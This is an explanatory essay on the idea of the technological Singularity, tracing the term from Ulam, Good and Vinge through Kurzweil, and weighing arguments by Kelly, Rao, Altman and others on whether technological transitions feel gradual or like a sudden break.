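# Is technological change felt as gradual or as a sudden break, and what follows for the idea of the Singularity?

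## What the Singularity is, and four ways a change can be sudden

The technological Singularity is a predicted transition in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and transforms human life. Some writers would identify it by extreme speed, others by the arrival of superhuman minds, and others by the point at which forecasting fails. The Singularity thesis is the claim that such a transition will happen or has already begun.

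Much of the argument over the thesis is about how sudden the change would be. Gradualism is the view that people living through a technological transition experience it as continuous and ordinary, however large it looks from a distance. Its opponents expect superhuman machines to arrive as a shock. Other critics accept that the curves of technological progress are smooth, but object that they leave out the moments when people come to see themselves and their world differently. These groups are often arguing about different things, because a change can be sudden in one respect and gradual in another.

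### Where the word comes from

The idea of the Singularity entered print in Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which give "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life as people had known it could not go on.

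Ulam wrote only that progress gave the appearance of approaching a singularity, and he did not make clear whether the word was his own or von Neumann's. The remark just before this in the memoir is about values. Von Neumann worried that people might lose their curiosity about science and that entirely different things might come to occupy the human mind. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Near such a point, a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, rather than simply going to infinity. Both men knew the term, but the memoir does not settle whether either of them meant it technically.

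I. J. Good, a British mathematician, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he thought people would more likely than not build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

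Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word "Singularity" popular. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Max More traced the word's popularity to Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. The standard statement of the idea is Vinge's later paper for a NASA symposium, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). In it he quoted Ulam and Good and listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He expected it to come very fast, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", but he considered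 superhumanity, not speed, "the essence" of the Singularity. He remarked that von Neumann, by contrast, seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

Kurzweil approached the subject through measurement. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described the Singularity as a future period when technical change would be so fast and so deep that it would transform human life irreversibly, and he dated it to 2045. He based the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarizes from his earlier writing. People use the best methods of one stage to create the next, so progress feeds on itself. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it. Each method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it and the overall trend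 continues.

Kurzweil's curves are exponential. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Savings at 7 percent interest, for example, double about every ten years but never become infinite. Kurzweil adds that the rate of growth itself rises exponentially, which makes the curve steeper but still finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If a quantity doubles in 16 years, then in 8, then in 4, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within 32 years. No real quantity can follow such a formula to infinity, so some other process has to take over first. Whether technology has ever grown like this is an empirical question, and the Singularity thesis in Vinge's form does not depend on the answer.

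### Three claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticize Vinge's idea. Thirteen of them wrote commentaries, Vinge replied, and Hanson put the exchange online as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most useful contribution for understanding the disagreement, distinguishing three claims within the word "Singularity". The first, which he called verticality, is that technological development will at some point become so fast that its curve looks almost vertical. The second, superintelligence, is that people will create an intelligence greater than human. The third, unpredictability, is that the future beyond some date can't be predicted from present knowledge.

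Any of these could be true without the others. Superhuman machines might arrive while factories, laboratories and laws still change at their old pace. Mature nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, might speed up engineering enormously without any superhuman mind. Bostrom expected very fast progress in that case but declined to call it a singularity. The future can also be unpredictable without machine intelligence, since nobody in 1900 could have described 1950 in useful detail. Bostrom considered a case in which superintelligence and verticality both came true but the future stayed fairly predictable. He asked whether we should then say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling so that people would not argue past each other.

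He also thought unpredictability was a much stronger claim than its supporters realized. It means that people cannot know what the world will be like after the Singularity, not just that they know little about it now. Someone who believed this would have no reason to steer the transition, since she could not predict the effects of anything she did.

Vinge conceded in his reply that verticality was just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. He still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he defended only the milder claim that progress after their arrival would be less understandable than past advances and different in kind. In the mailing-list discussion that followed (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson was exasperated by how little Vinge was still claiming. He thought Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come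 when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept.

Hanson meant this as a complaint, but it also helps clarify whether a Singularity must be sudden. If superhuman intelligence is the only essential part, a Singularity can be slow. Vinge accepted this. In posts exchanged with Finney and colleagues, he sorted the possibilities into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and a case in which the Singularity does not happen "or is not recognizable". He recalled a man at a 1982 AI conference who thought that one gentle version had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan, another participant, similarly argued that firms and markets already do things no single person can grasp, so superhuman accomplishments have been with us since people had money, writing and law. Sullivan's version is very different from Good's machine, and it shows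 that the claim that a Singularity "has begun" can easily become true by definition once a writer requires neither speed nor machinery.

By 2009, "singularity" had nine meanings in circulation, by Sandberg's count. In one of them, it is the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Sandberg grouped the main uses under accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and a prediction horizon, and credited Bostrom with noticing this grouping first. The ninth meaning was infinite progress in finite time. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought that plausible, and he regretted that the word led critics to dismiss the whole subject as bad physics.

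People confuse two metaphors behind the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or its derivative stops being defined. In physics, it is a region where gravity gives matter infinite density, according to a dictionary definition cited in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*. Vinge borrowed the term from general relativity only to describe a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He did not think anything would become infinite, and he agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness.

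An event horizon, unlike a singularity, is a boundary around a black hole. No light or other signal can escape from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see past it. Writers use this image when they mean that the future is hidden. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of introductory answers about the Singularity, objected that physics works well at the horizon and predicts in detail what happens to an object that crosses it. The theory breaks down only at or near the singularity. The horizon limits what outsiders can see, but according to general relativity, a traveler who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special when crossing it.

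So the two metaphors suggest quite different experiences, and a writer who switches between them can seem to have shown more than she has. A prediction horizon is the point in the future beyond which people today cannot usefully forecast. Like an event horizon, it marks a limit on what we can see from where we are now, and it leaves open what life will be like for the people who eventually live beyond it and whether any particular day on the way there will seem strange to them.

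### A freezing lake

We can ask four questions about any supposedly sudden change: whether a measured quantity jumps, whether some quantity crosses a threshold, whether people feel a break, and whether there is a turning point in meaning. The answers can differ widely, as they do for a lake in a cold country in the weeks around the first ice.

The lake loses heat day after day. A graph of its heat over time has no step, even on the night the surface freezes, because water releases heat gradually as it turns to ice. In technology, the corresponding step would be a jump in progress, a sudden departure of a measured technical quantity from its earlier trend. If engineers had been improving a battery's capacity by 5 percent a year and then doubled it in one year, that would be a jump. But if a quantity has doubled every year for a decade, doubling again this year is not a jump, because it follows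 the trend.

The ice also thickens smoothly, but two centimeters of it will break under a walker, while ten centimeters of clear, sound ice will generally hold one. The ice crosses a threshold somewhere in between, a level at which a smoothly growing quantity begins to have effects of a new kind. At that point, a few more millimeters make the ice strong enough to walk on. You can't identify those millimeters from a graph of thickness alone; you also have to know how much walkers weigh.

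A woman who lives on the shore sees the lake every morning, and it always looks much as it did the day before. Her brother comes home after six weeks away and finds it very different. A felt break is a change that the people living through it experience as dividing a before from an after. The sister lived through this change without experiencing one. Much of the brother's surprise comes from having been away, and by midwinter he too will have stopped remarking on the ice. Normalization is the similar process by which a new technology comes to seem a familiar part of ordinary life.

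Suppose, finally, that a boy falls through the ice one winter and nearly drowns. His family never sees the lake as a playground again, though the ice was no thinner than in other years and the neighbors keep skating. For the family this is a turning point in meaning, an event after which a person or community understands itself or its world differently, whatever the size of the technical step. Such an event often comes with a felt break, but each can occur without the other. A power cut sharply interrupts an evening without changing how anyone sees the world. And a person may realize only years later that a conversation she barely noticed at the time changed what she thought her life was for.

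Machine intelligence can produce the same mismatches. Sandberg describes a simple model, after a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly, as *a* + *bt*, from a very low start. People are poor at distinguishing levels of intelligence far below their own, but much better near the human level. Sandberg therefore assumes that perceived intelligence grows exponentially, as *e* to the power *a* + *bt*. To an onlooker, the machines stay stupid for a long time and then seem to leap, though their intelligence has risen at a constant rate. Sandberg offers no experiment to support the assumption about perception, but the model shows how steady progress could feel like a sudden break.

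The opposite combination is also possible, in which a large technical step comes to seem normal before most people have noticed it. Vinge partly anticipated this. He predicted that as the Singularity approached, even radical ideas, including the idea of the Singularity, would quickly become commonplace, but he thought the event might still be a great surprise.

Kurzweil and Good address different questions. Kurzweil's case is mainly about measured quantities, and his curves are smooth by design. Good's is about a threshold, the level of ability at which a machine can improve on its designers' work. He thought an intelligence explosion would follow. Bostrom's idea of verticality corresponds to Kurzweil's concern, and his idea of superintelligence to Good's. His third idea, unpredictability, is about what people can foresee, so it answers none of the four questions.

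Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who holds that a transition of this kind is invisible to those inside it, is talking about felt breaks. So are psychologists who study how quickly people adapt to new circumstances. Both can accept everything on Kurzweil's graphs. Vinge's view does conflict with theirs, because he starts from a threshold and also predicts that people will experience the old rules disappearing all at once. The critics who want room for emotional and spiritual significance are asking about turning points in meaning. They could be right about those even if every measured curve is smooth and most people felt no break at the time.

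## The view that a transition is invisible to those inside it

Kelly wrote the essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* in 2006 as part of The Technium, a book he was writing in public on his website. Its title is a reply to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Kelly accepts that something like a singularity seems to be under way with computers and the web, but he thinks nobody will be able to point to it while it happens. He reposted the essay in 2026 with a new note, in which he calls the technological Singularity "an ongoing illusion" that will always appear to lie just ahead, even if the real shift is already past.

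The essay treats two arguments as one. The curve argument is that exponential growth looks the same from every point on the curve, so the steep part always seems to be now. The levels argument is that when a new level of organization forms, as a mind forms out of neurons, only something at the new level can perceive it. These are in tension, because the curve argument implies that there is no special moment to notice, while the levels argument requires one that people miss. So a good reply to one may not answer the other.

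### Why the steep part always seems to be now

An observer tracks a hypothetical quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. In years 10, 20 and 30, the observer charts the past ten years, with the top of the vertical axis at the current value.

| Years before the drawing | Chart drawn in year 10 | Chart drawn in year 20 | Chart drawn in year 30 | Height on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
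| 5 | 32 | 32,768 | 33,554,432 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 256 | 262,144 | 268,435,456 | 25% |
| 1 | 512 | 524,288 | 536,870,912 | 50% |
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 | 100% |

The three pictures are identical, although their numbers differ by factors of a thousand. In a picture drawn in year *T*, the height of the point for year *t* is 2^*t* divided by 2^*T*, which depends only on how long before *T* it was. The line in each picture stays near the bottom for years and then rises steeply at the right-hand edge. Someone drawing in year 20 would think she was living at the takeoff. In a picture drawn ten years later, her whole chart fits into the bottom thousandth of the page.

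Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of an exponential, the stage at which it begins to look explosive. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist Theodore Modis drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Kelly goes further and wrongly says that the slope is infinite wherever you stop the chart. A quantity that doubles yearly has a slope of about 0.69 times its current value per year, which is finite at every date. Modis's charts do show that a steep-looking curve is no evidence that anything unusual is happening now.

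Rescaling the time axis has the same effect. In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten imagines a bank account that grows at 1 percent a year and so doubles in about 70 years. Plotted over 700 years, its balance gives the table's picture again. But a person with that account lives through roughly one doubling, while a person whose computers double in power every year might live through eighty. The two cases look alike only if you stretch the human lifetime along with the axis.

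How a transition feels therefore depends on whether people's expectations rise with the technology. Kevin Kenny, a reader of Felten's post, thought they generally do, because people perceive proportional rather than absolute change. An extra hundred operations a second made a huge difference when the alternative was a clerk with a ledger, but nobody would notice it on a machine that performs billions. If Kenny is right, steady doubling feels much the same at every date. Sandberg assumed the reverse in a model of machine intelligence, that steady progress feels explosive. A book review in Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* argues that although an exponential is the same everywhere, observers whose own standards stay roughly constant will still find that its consequences reach a knee. I see no conflict between Kenny and the review, because people adjust some standards and not others. They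 expect faster computers as computers improve, but they don't come to think their town needs fewer jobs.

### The dispute over the "Countdown to Singularity"

Kelly's main exhibit is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart from Kurzweil's book that plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, which means the gap after an event is a fixed share of the event's age. An event 2 billion years ago was followed by another about a billion years later, and an event 2,000 years ago was followed by another about a thousand years later.

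The blogger Kevin Drum agreed with Kurzweil about machine intelligence but thought this chart cheated, because it stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kelly reprinted the extended chart and drew a broader moral. If Benjamin Franklin had made the chart in 1800, he wrote, it would have put the singularity in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but any chart-maker of the time will do.)

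Extending the line into the future is misleading because of the axis. On a logarithmic scale that runs back from the present, the stretch from 300 years ago to 30 takes up as much space as the stretch from 3 billion years ago to 300 million, and the present never appears, however wide the chart. If every gap between events is a fixed share of the distance to the present, the gaps must shrink to nothing at the present, whichever year the chart-maker counts back from. Kurzweil told Drum by email that such a line shows only that a process has accelerated and cannot run into the future. To extend a trend, he said, you need an ordinary time axis, as in his chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and cell phones.

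The results depend heavily on the year from which one counts back. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Andrey Korotayev fitted a curve to one version of Kurzweil's milestones and let the data determine that year. The best fit was 2029, with each gap between milestones about half the time remaining until then. By that formula, the wait for the next milestone was about twelve years as of 2005, so Drum got weekly inventions because he counted back from 2005. Korotayev also points out that a straight line on two logarithmic axes means hyperbolic growth, which singles out a date, and that Kurzweil mistakenly called the pattern exponential. Kelly made the same mistake, so his argument about exponentials does not strictly apply to his main example.

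His remark about 1800 holds up better than one might expect. Suppose that milestones were converging on 2029 by Korotayev's formula, with successive ones in 429, 1229 and 1629. The gap after the first is 58 percent of that milestone's age in 1800, and the gap after the second is 70 percent. On a perfectly straight line, the two percentages would be equal, but you could hardly see the difference on a chart that covers billions of years. A careful chart-maker could have found it in the numbers, but only from the latest few events, whose importance is hardest to judge.

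Someone also has to choose the events. Modis, whose articles supplied Kurzweil's data, acknowledged that one of his lists came without dates and he added them himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that one source was a biology professor's class assignment. Kurzweil then counted an average of thirteen of the lists as a further independent source.

Even careful lists may share a bias. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber compiled a list of great events in which the intervals halve repeatedly toward 2040. He warned readers that he was born in 1963 and would like to be alive then. He also imagined a historian in 1525 listing printing in Europe around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If those intervals kept halving, they would shrink to nothing around 1540.

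Schmidhuber suspects that such lists reflect how people remember. Suppose important events happen at a constant rate, but historians keep four from the last century, four from the two centuries before it and four from the four centuries before those. The average gaps will be 25, 50 and 100 years, and a steady history will look like an accelerating one. In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (2020), Korotayev accepted that biased perception can produce such a curve but argued that real acceleration was the main cause. He also found nearly the same curve in a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently from other sources. That makes copying unlikely, but Panov and Modis were both looking back from about 2000, so their lists could both have the bias Schmidhuber suspects.

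Modis (2025) returned to the problem in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on his list beside the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He still thought that the greatest milestones would be remembered, and that his recent results depended mostly on the period since the Renaissance, from which historians are unlikely to have forgotten anything of that rank. This is a reasonable answer to the concern that major milestones have been forgotten, but a weaker one to the concern that recent events have been ranked higher than later generations will rank them.

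### Kurzweil's reply

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) granted much of the curve argument. He wrote that exponential growth is smooth and continuous and looks mathematically the same everywhere, and he agreed that the Singularity is not a discrete event. He considered infinity irrelevant because his metaphor was the event horizon. Seeing past it is hard but not impossible, he added, so people can still say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

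He then argued that smooth growth is still "explosive" once it reaches levels that transform the world. His example was the Arpanet, the research network that grew into the Internet. When it went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it went from 10 million nodes to 20 million, then 40 million and 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second had far greater consequences.

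The rest of the reply dealt with Kelly's doubts about machine intelligence. Kelly had pointed out that a chimp is much smarter than an ant but can't build a mind smarter than itself, and that humans might be in the same position. Kurzweil answered that a few small genetic changes, totaling some tens of thousands of bytes, gave humans a larger cortex and a usable thumb, and that people were already simulating parts of the brain. He expected them to work out the principles of its several hundred regions within about twenty years. Kelly had also called Kurzweil's comparison of neurons with transistors crude. Kurzweil replied that, based on four methods of estimation, the hardware needed to re-create the brain's functions would have to perform between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. As for the software, he argued that the brain's design must be far simpler than the brain itself, because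 the genome that contains it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

The Arpanet example is a good answer to the curve argument. Kelly's graphs match because the vertical axis is rescaled for each date, but the world's population does not grow a thousandfold in ten years along with the network. A shopkeeper deciding whether to sell online needs to know how many customers she can reach, and that number is very different at 10 million nodes than at 10,000. Her customers give the network's curve a fixed standard of comparison, as the walker's weight did for the ice, and Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is meant to do the same for machine intelligence.

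In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) allowed that one could define the knee as the point where growth begins to affect society very seriously, but he objected that this definition is subjective and highly uncertain. For example, in his earlier article he put the start of the world's population explosion at about 1950, while some historians put it three hundred years earlier, in the middle of the seventeenth century. It is also hard to say when the Arpanet became important, since no particular node made it so. Other thresholds are much sharper, such as a program beating the world chess champion.

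### What freezing water does and does not settle

Freezing water is the usual example of a gradual cause with an abrupt effect. Water cooled one degree at a time from 5 degrees Celsius to 1 stays liquid, but a little below zero it normally becomes solid. Physicists call this change a phase transition. It takes only a small drop in temperature, no larger than the earlier ones that left the water liquid.

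Freezing is abrupt with respect to temperature, but it can be slow in time. Freezing a gram of water requires removing about eighty times as much heat as cooling it by one degree. If a freezer removes heat at a steady rate and first cools the water by one degree a minute, the water then takes about eighty minutes to freeze, while its temperature stays constant and the ice spreads. But very clean, undisturbed water can stay liquid several degrees below zero until a knock on the bottle makes ice crystals spread through it in seconds. So a phase transition is always a change in kind, but it can look fast or slow to someone watching.

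A reader of the 2026 repost told Kelly that charts can show that no rate of growth is special, but that phase transitions are not about rates. They occur, the reader wrote, when the rules of coordination change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had conflated the two, and said that a phase transition could come "any day now". He can therefore no longer use the curve argument against sudden change. He can still make the levels argument, because a person who believes that the transition could come tomorrow may also believe that nobody will notice it.

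### Whether people can perceive a new level from below

Kelly called the levels argument his most important point, and Kurzweil's reply does not address it. Kelly wrote that technological transitions of this kind are "completely imperceptible" from within. He argued that a mind is a singularity compared with a neuron, but from the neuron's point of view, neurons only accumulate slowly and smoothly. He thought people also acquired language and writing without perceiving the change. He retells a friend's story about a caveman who suddenly realizes that he and the others around the fire are talking, and tries to tell them, but they suspect him of drinking. Kelly says this could never have happened. When he described the idea to the technology investor Esther Dyson, she said that everyone has a similar experience each day on waking up. In a dream you don't know that you could wake, but you understand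 what happened when you look back.

None of these examples shows that people could not perceive a technological transition. A neuron has no point of view, so it would miss any change, sudden or slow. People are also parts of larger systems, but they can study those systems. Economists, for example, take part in the economy and can still measure recessions. Kelly's comparison assumes that humans relate to the coming order as neurons relate to a mind, which is what he needs to show.

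The caveman story is invented, and it is funny because one caveman does notice. Language probably took so many generations to begin that no one lived through enough of the change to compare the start with the end. If nobody noticed the real beginning of language, this is a simpler explanation than levels. It would not apply to a change that took ten years.

Dyson's example may support the opposing view. Some dreamers know that they are dreaming, and although a sleeper usually doesn't see waking coming, she knows within moments that it has happened. Waking divides her morning sharply into before and after, which is closer to Vinge's picture of the Singularity than to Kelly's.

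Some historical evidence counts against the levels argument, but it is weaker than it looks. Modis writes that people instantly recognized the importance of most of his milestones, such as the Internet and AI, and recognized that of nuclear energy well before it arrived. But he dates each milestone from when society began to feel its effects significantly, not from the invention, which tends to make recognition look prompt.

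Thresholds only partly answer the levels argument. When a smoothly growing quantity crosses a threshold, people may be able to perceive some of the effects with the faculties they already have. Someone who knows nothing about crystals can still find that a frozen lake bears their weight. Kelly could reply that people would notice only surface changes, such as email and online shops, and miss the new form of organization that these were creating. He does say that things will speed up and that the speed will hide the real change, which is in the rules of the game. But this reply risks being impossible to refute, because anything people notice can be dismissed as not the real change.

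His forecast is easier to test. He expected life over the following hundred years to seem ordinary and continuous, certainly not cataclysmic, until people slowly recognized that something new had been there for a while. But this does not follow from the levels argument, even if that argument is correct, because people can feel a change without understanding it. A depositor who loses her savings in a bank run may have no idea how the banking system works and still remember that week as a sudden break in her life.

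A more modest version of Kelly's idea appears in a reader's comment on *The Perpetual History of Covert Wonder*, a Snarkmarket blog post about his essay. The commenter suggests that such changes are too big and gradual to see from inside, and that people are too busy or shortsighted to look. He gives the example of computers beating humans at chess, which stopped seeming like a threshold once it had happened. This version depends on the speed of the change and the limits of attention, and doesn't require a barrier between levels. For a change that takes years instead of generations, it depends above all on how quickly people get used to things.

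## The view that people adapt too quickly to feel a break

Kelly thinks people inside a technological transition cannot perceive it. Other Gradualists think people do perceive it but soon stop finding it remarkable. Someone may be astonished when he first talks to a computer program that answers in fluent sentences, and annoyed a few months later when it is slow. On this view, people don't feel a break because their surprise at each novelty wears off before the next novelty can add to it.

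This view is easier to test than Kelly's idea because it predicts a reaction followed by a decline, and researchers can measure both. It depends on how fast people adjust compared with how fast things change. If people take five years to get used to a change and an equally large one arrives every six months, they will never catch up.

### Rao on how the future comes to seem normal

The writer Venkatesh Rao gave a detailed version of this view in a 2012 essay on his blog, Ribbonfarm. He was puzzled that the future always seems about to happen but never seems to arrive. His cell phone worked better than Captain Kirk's communicator in *Star Trek*, yet he didn't feel he was living in the future he had once imagined. Part of the explanation is normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as usual. Rao wanted to know how people with this bias still build and use radically new things.

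Rao argues that people live in a "Manufactured Normalcy Field", a familiar sense of a static, continuous present that they maintain partly by design. When a technology becomes common enough, they absorb it by thinking of it in terms of something they already know. They understood the web as a collection of documents. A smartphone is a handheld computer on which voice calls are a minor feature, but people think of it as a phone. Rao thinks they could almost as naturally have seen it as a calculator that lets you talk to your friends. Facebook runs on warehouses full of processors, but its users think of it as a school yearbook with everybody in it.

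Designers make a break harder to feel by hiding what is strange about new technology. Rao holds that successful products barely change the user's experience, however much the underlying technology has changed, and that this is the whole point of user-experience design. He cites Google Wave, a short-lived tool that combined email, chat and shared documents, as a product that failed because people could not relate it to anything familiar.

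Specialists deal with much of what remains. People who sequence DNA every day encounter the genomic future mainly as equipment to operate and symbols to manipulate. Rao thinks people mostly understand a technology well enough to use it, but not what it really is. He imagines phoning someone in 3000 BC, with perfect translation. You could explain that many countries consider women the equals of men, but not how gene sequencing works. Rao concludes that you don't understand your own present. This doesn't follow, since a geneticist would have the same trouble with a listener who had never heard of cells.

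Rao's main example is air travel. A jetliner flies at 500 miles per hour and can briefly make the people inside it weightless. Airlines keep climb rates, bank angles and acceleration within strict limits, so the typical passenger feels only what an ancestor could have felt on a fast chariot or a boat. Fighter pilots and astronauts experience flight more fully, after long training. Passengers do so without training in the occasional emergency when an airliner drops 10,000 feet in seconds.

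The example explains why a flight feels ordinary, but not why the effects of flying should feel ordinary too. A woman who emigrated from Ireland to Boston in 1850 would probably never see her parents again, while her descendants can fly back for a funeral the next day. A family that lives on two continents notices that difference, however smooth the flight is. Rao mentions that the journey from India to America once took months and now takes 17 hours, but he treats this as a fact that people can't really absorb.

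He also describes a change that specialists cannot handle for everyone else, as pilots do with flying. He thinks widespread obesity suggests that abundant food arrived before people knew whether they could cope with it. Each person has to manage their own eating. Losing a job to a machine is similar because nobody else can go through it for you.

Rao doubts that the sense of normality will last. He thinks that each new technology stretches it further, and that in terms of user experience people still live in a badly stretched version of the fifteenth century. He worries less about the speed of change than about this sense stretching so thin that it bursts. For example, if the idea of the web as a set of documents suddenly stopped working, people might no longer understand the Internet. In his view, normality breaks down a couple of times in every human lifetime, and the decades since the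 Second World War were unusually stable, except in places like Vietnam. He fears a permanent collapse, which he calls "Future Nausea", in which people could still earn a living by constantly reinventing themselves but would lose any continuous sense of the present.

Rao expects long periods of calm with occasional felt breaks. The clearest break he names is a world war, which was terrible for reasons largely unrelated to unfamiliar technology. His theory is also hard to test, because he offers no way to tell beforehand how close the sense of normality is to bursting. If people stay calm, he can say that it has stretched, and if they panic, that it has burst. He mostly discusses successful products, which we would expect people to find easy to understand.

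A more useful implication of the essay is that making new things seem normal takes work. One of Rao's readers gave the example of mealworms, which are supposedly an efficient source of protein but which people won't eat if you call them bugs. Someone has to find another way to present the food. That takes time, and if new technologies arrive faster than designers and marketers can find familiar forms for them, people will feel more of the strangeness.

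### Altman's gentle Singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expects even the arrival of superintelligence to feel manageable. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started, but that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be.

Rao's users make a new thing familiar by comparing it to an old one. Altman emphasizes that people's expectations rise. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. Once it can make a small program, they ask when it will create a company. In his words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects. In a December 2026 conference talk, covered in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*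 (2026), he also said that few people had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics, and predicted that people's expectations of it will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027.

Altman also writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This repeats the curve argument, and it fits a chart better than it fits how people remember change. He also asks readers to compare how a 2020 forecast of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded with what those five years were like. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) The years felt tamer than the forecast would have sounded. People may have adapted, as Altman suggests, but someone who heard the forecast in 2020 might also have pictured mass unemployment and robots in the streets, and neither had arrived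 by 2025.

Altman thinks the 2030s will probably be wildly different from any earlier time, although people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to quickly become much richer, and "if history is any guide" people will find new things to do and to want, as they did after the industrial revolution. In the same essay, he suggests that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even a month. If so, history may be a poor guide, because people in the industrial revolution had decades to adjust.

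### "This is the moment"

In July 2026, about a year after the essay, Altman told the podcaster Ti Morse that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that "this is the moment" (Morse, 2026, *How to Start a Startup*). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares the remark with the essay's more gradual picture.

The two statements agree that the Singularity has begun, since the essay had already said that the takeoff was under way. They also agree about how AI has progressed. In the same interview, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman said that AI had been advancing exponentially and that no single moment stood out as the tipping point. So by "the moment" he seems to have meant a period, and he was not reporting a jump in progress.

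There is more tension over how the change feels. Altman recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligence at lunch as a far-off dream, not very seriously, and said that they were now living in the moment they used to talk about. He seems to see a before and an after in his own life. He may have grown used to each new model as it came and still feel the difference when he remembers those lunches. People can adapt from day to day and still feel a break when something reminds them of what they once expected.

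Altman also called the present one of the "decisive periods" in which the curve can go one way or another. The essay described one smooth curve, and readers could easily conclude that the main task is to keep up. If the curve can still go either way, people have a choice to make, and they might miss it if everything feels normal. This doesn't directly contradict the essay, where Altman had written that society must solve the safety problems and share the benefits widely, but "the moment" suggests more urgency than "bit by bit".

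Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation begins while people are in control and daily life seems normal, each new capability could count as another sign that it has arrived. It is then hard to say what evidence would show that it has not.

Some people who work closely with AI have not got used to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described powerful AI as developing at breakneck speed in a world that was not coordinating to slow it down. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, wrote that he was struggling with the question "how do I get my mind right with living through the singularity?" He has had as much exposure to new AI systems as almost anyone, so if exposure were enough to make people adapt, he should be among the calmest. His example suggests that people's beliefs about what a technology will lead to can keep it from seeming normal, however familiar it becomes.

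### Getting used to AI, or not yet meeting it

In a November 2025 conversation published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, disagreed about how long life would keep feeling normal. Sutskever began by marveling that AI was real and seemed straight out of science fiction. Patel replied that it was also crazy how normal a slow takeoff felt. He would have expected investing 1 percent of GDP in AI to feel like a bigger deal.

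Sutskever said of the investment in AI that "we get used to things pretty fast," but added that it was also abstract. Most people only saw news reports of companies announcing dollar amounts, which nobody knew what to do with. Patel took this to mean that the average person would notice little difference, and he expected that to continue "even into the singularity". Sutskever disagreed. His remarks had been only about the investment announcements, and he expected strong economic forces to spread AI through the economy and people to feel its impact very strongly.

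His two reasons have different implications for the future. If life feels normal because people have adapted to AI, it may go on feeling normal as the systems improve. But if it feels normal because AI has hardly affected most people yet, they have not had to adapt, and we can't predict from their calm now how they will react once it affects them more.

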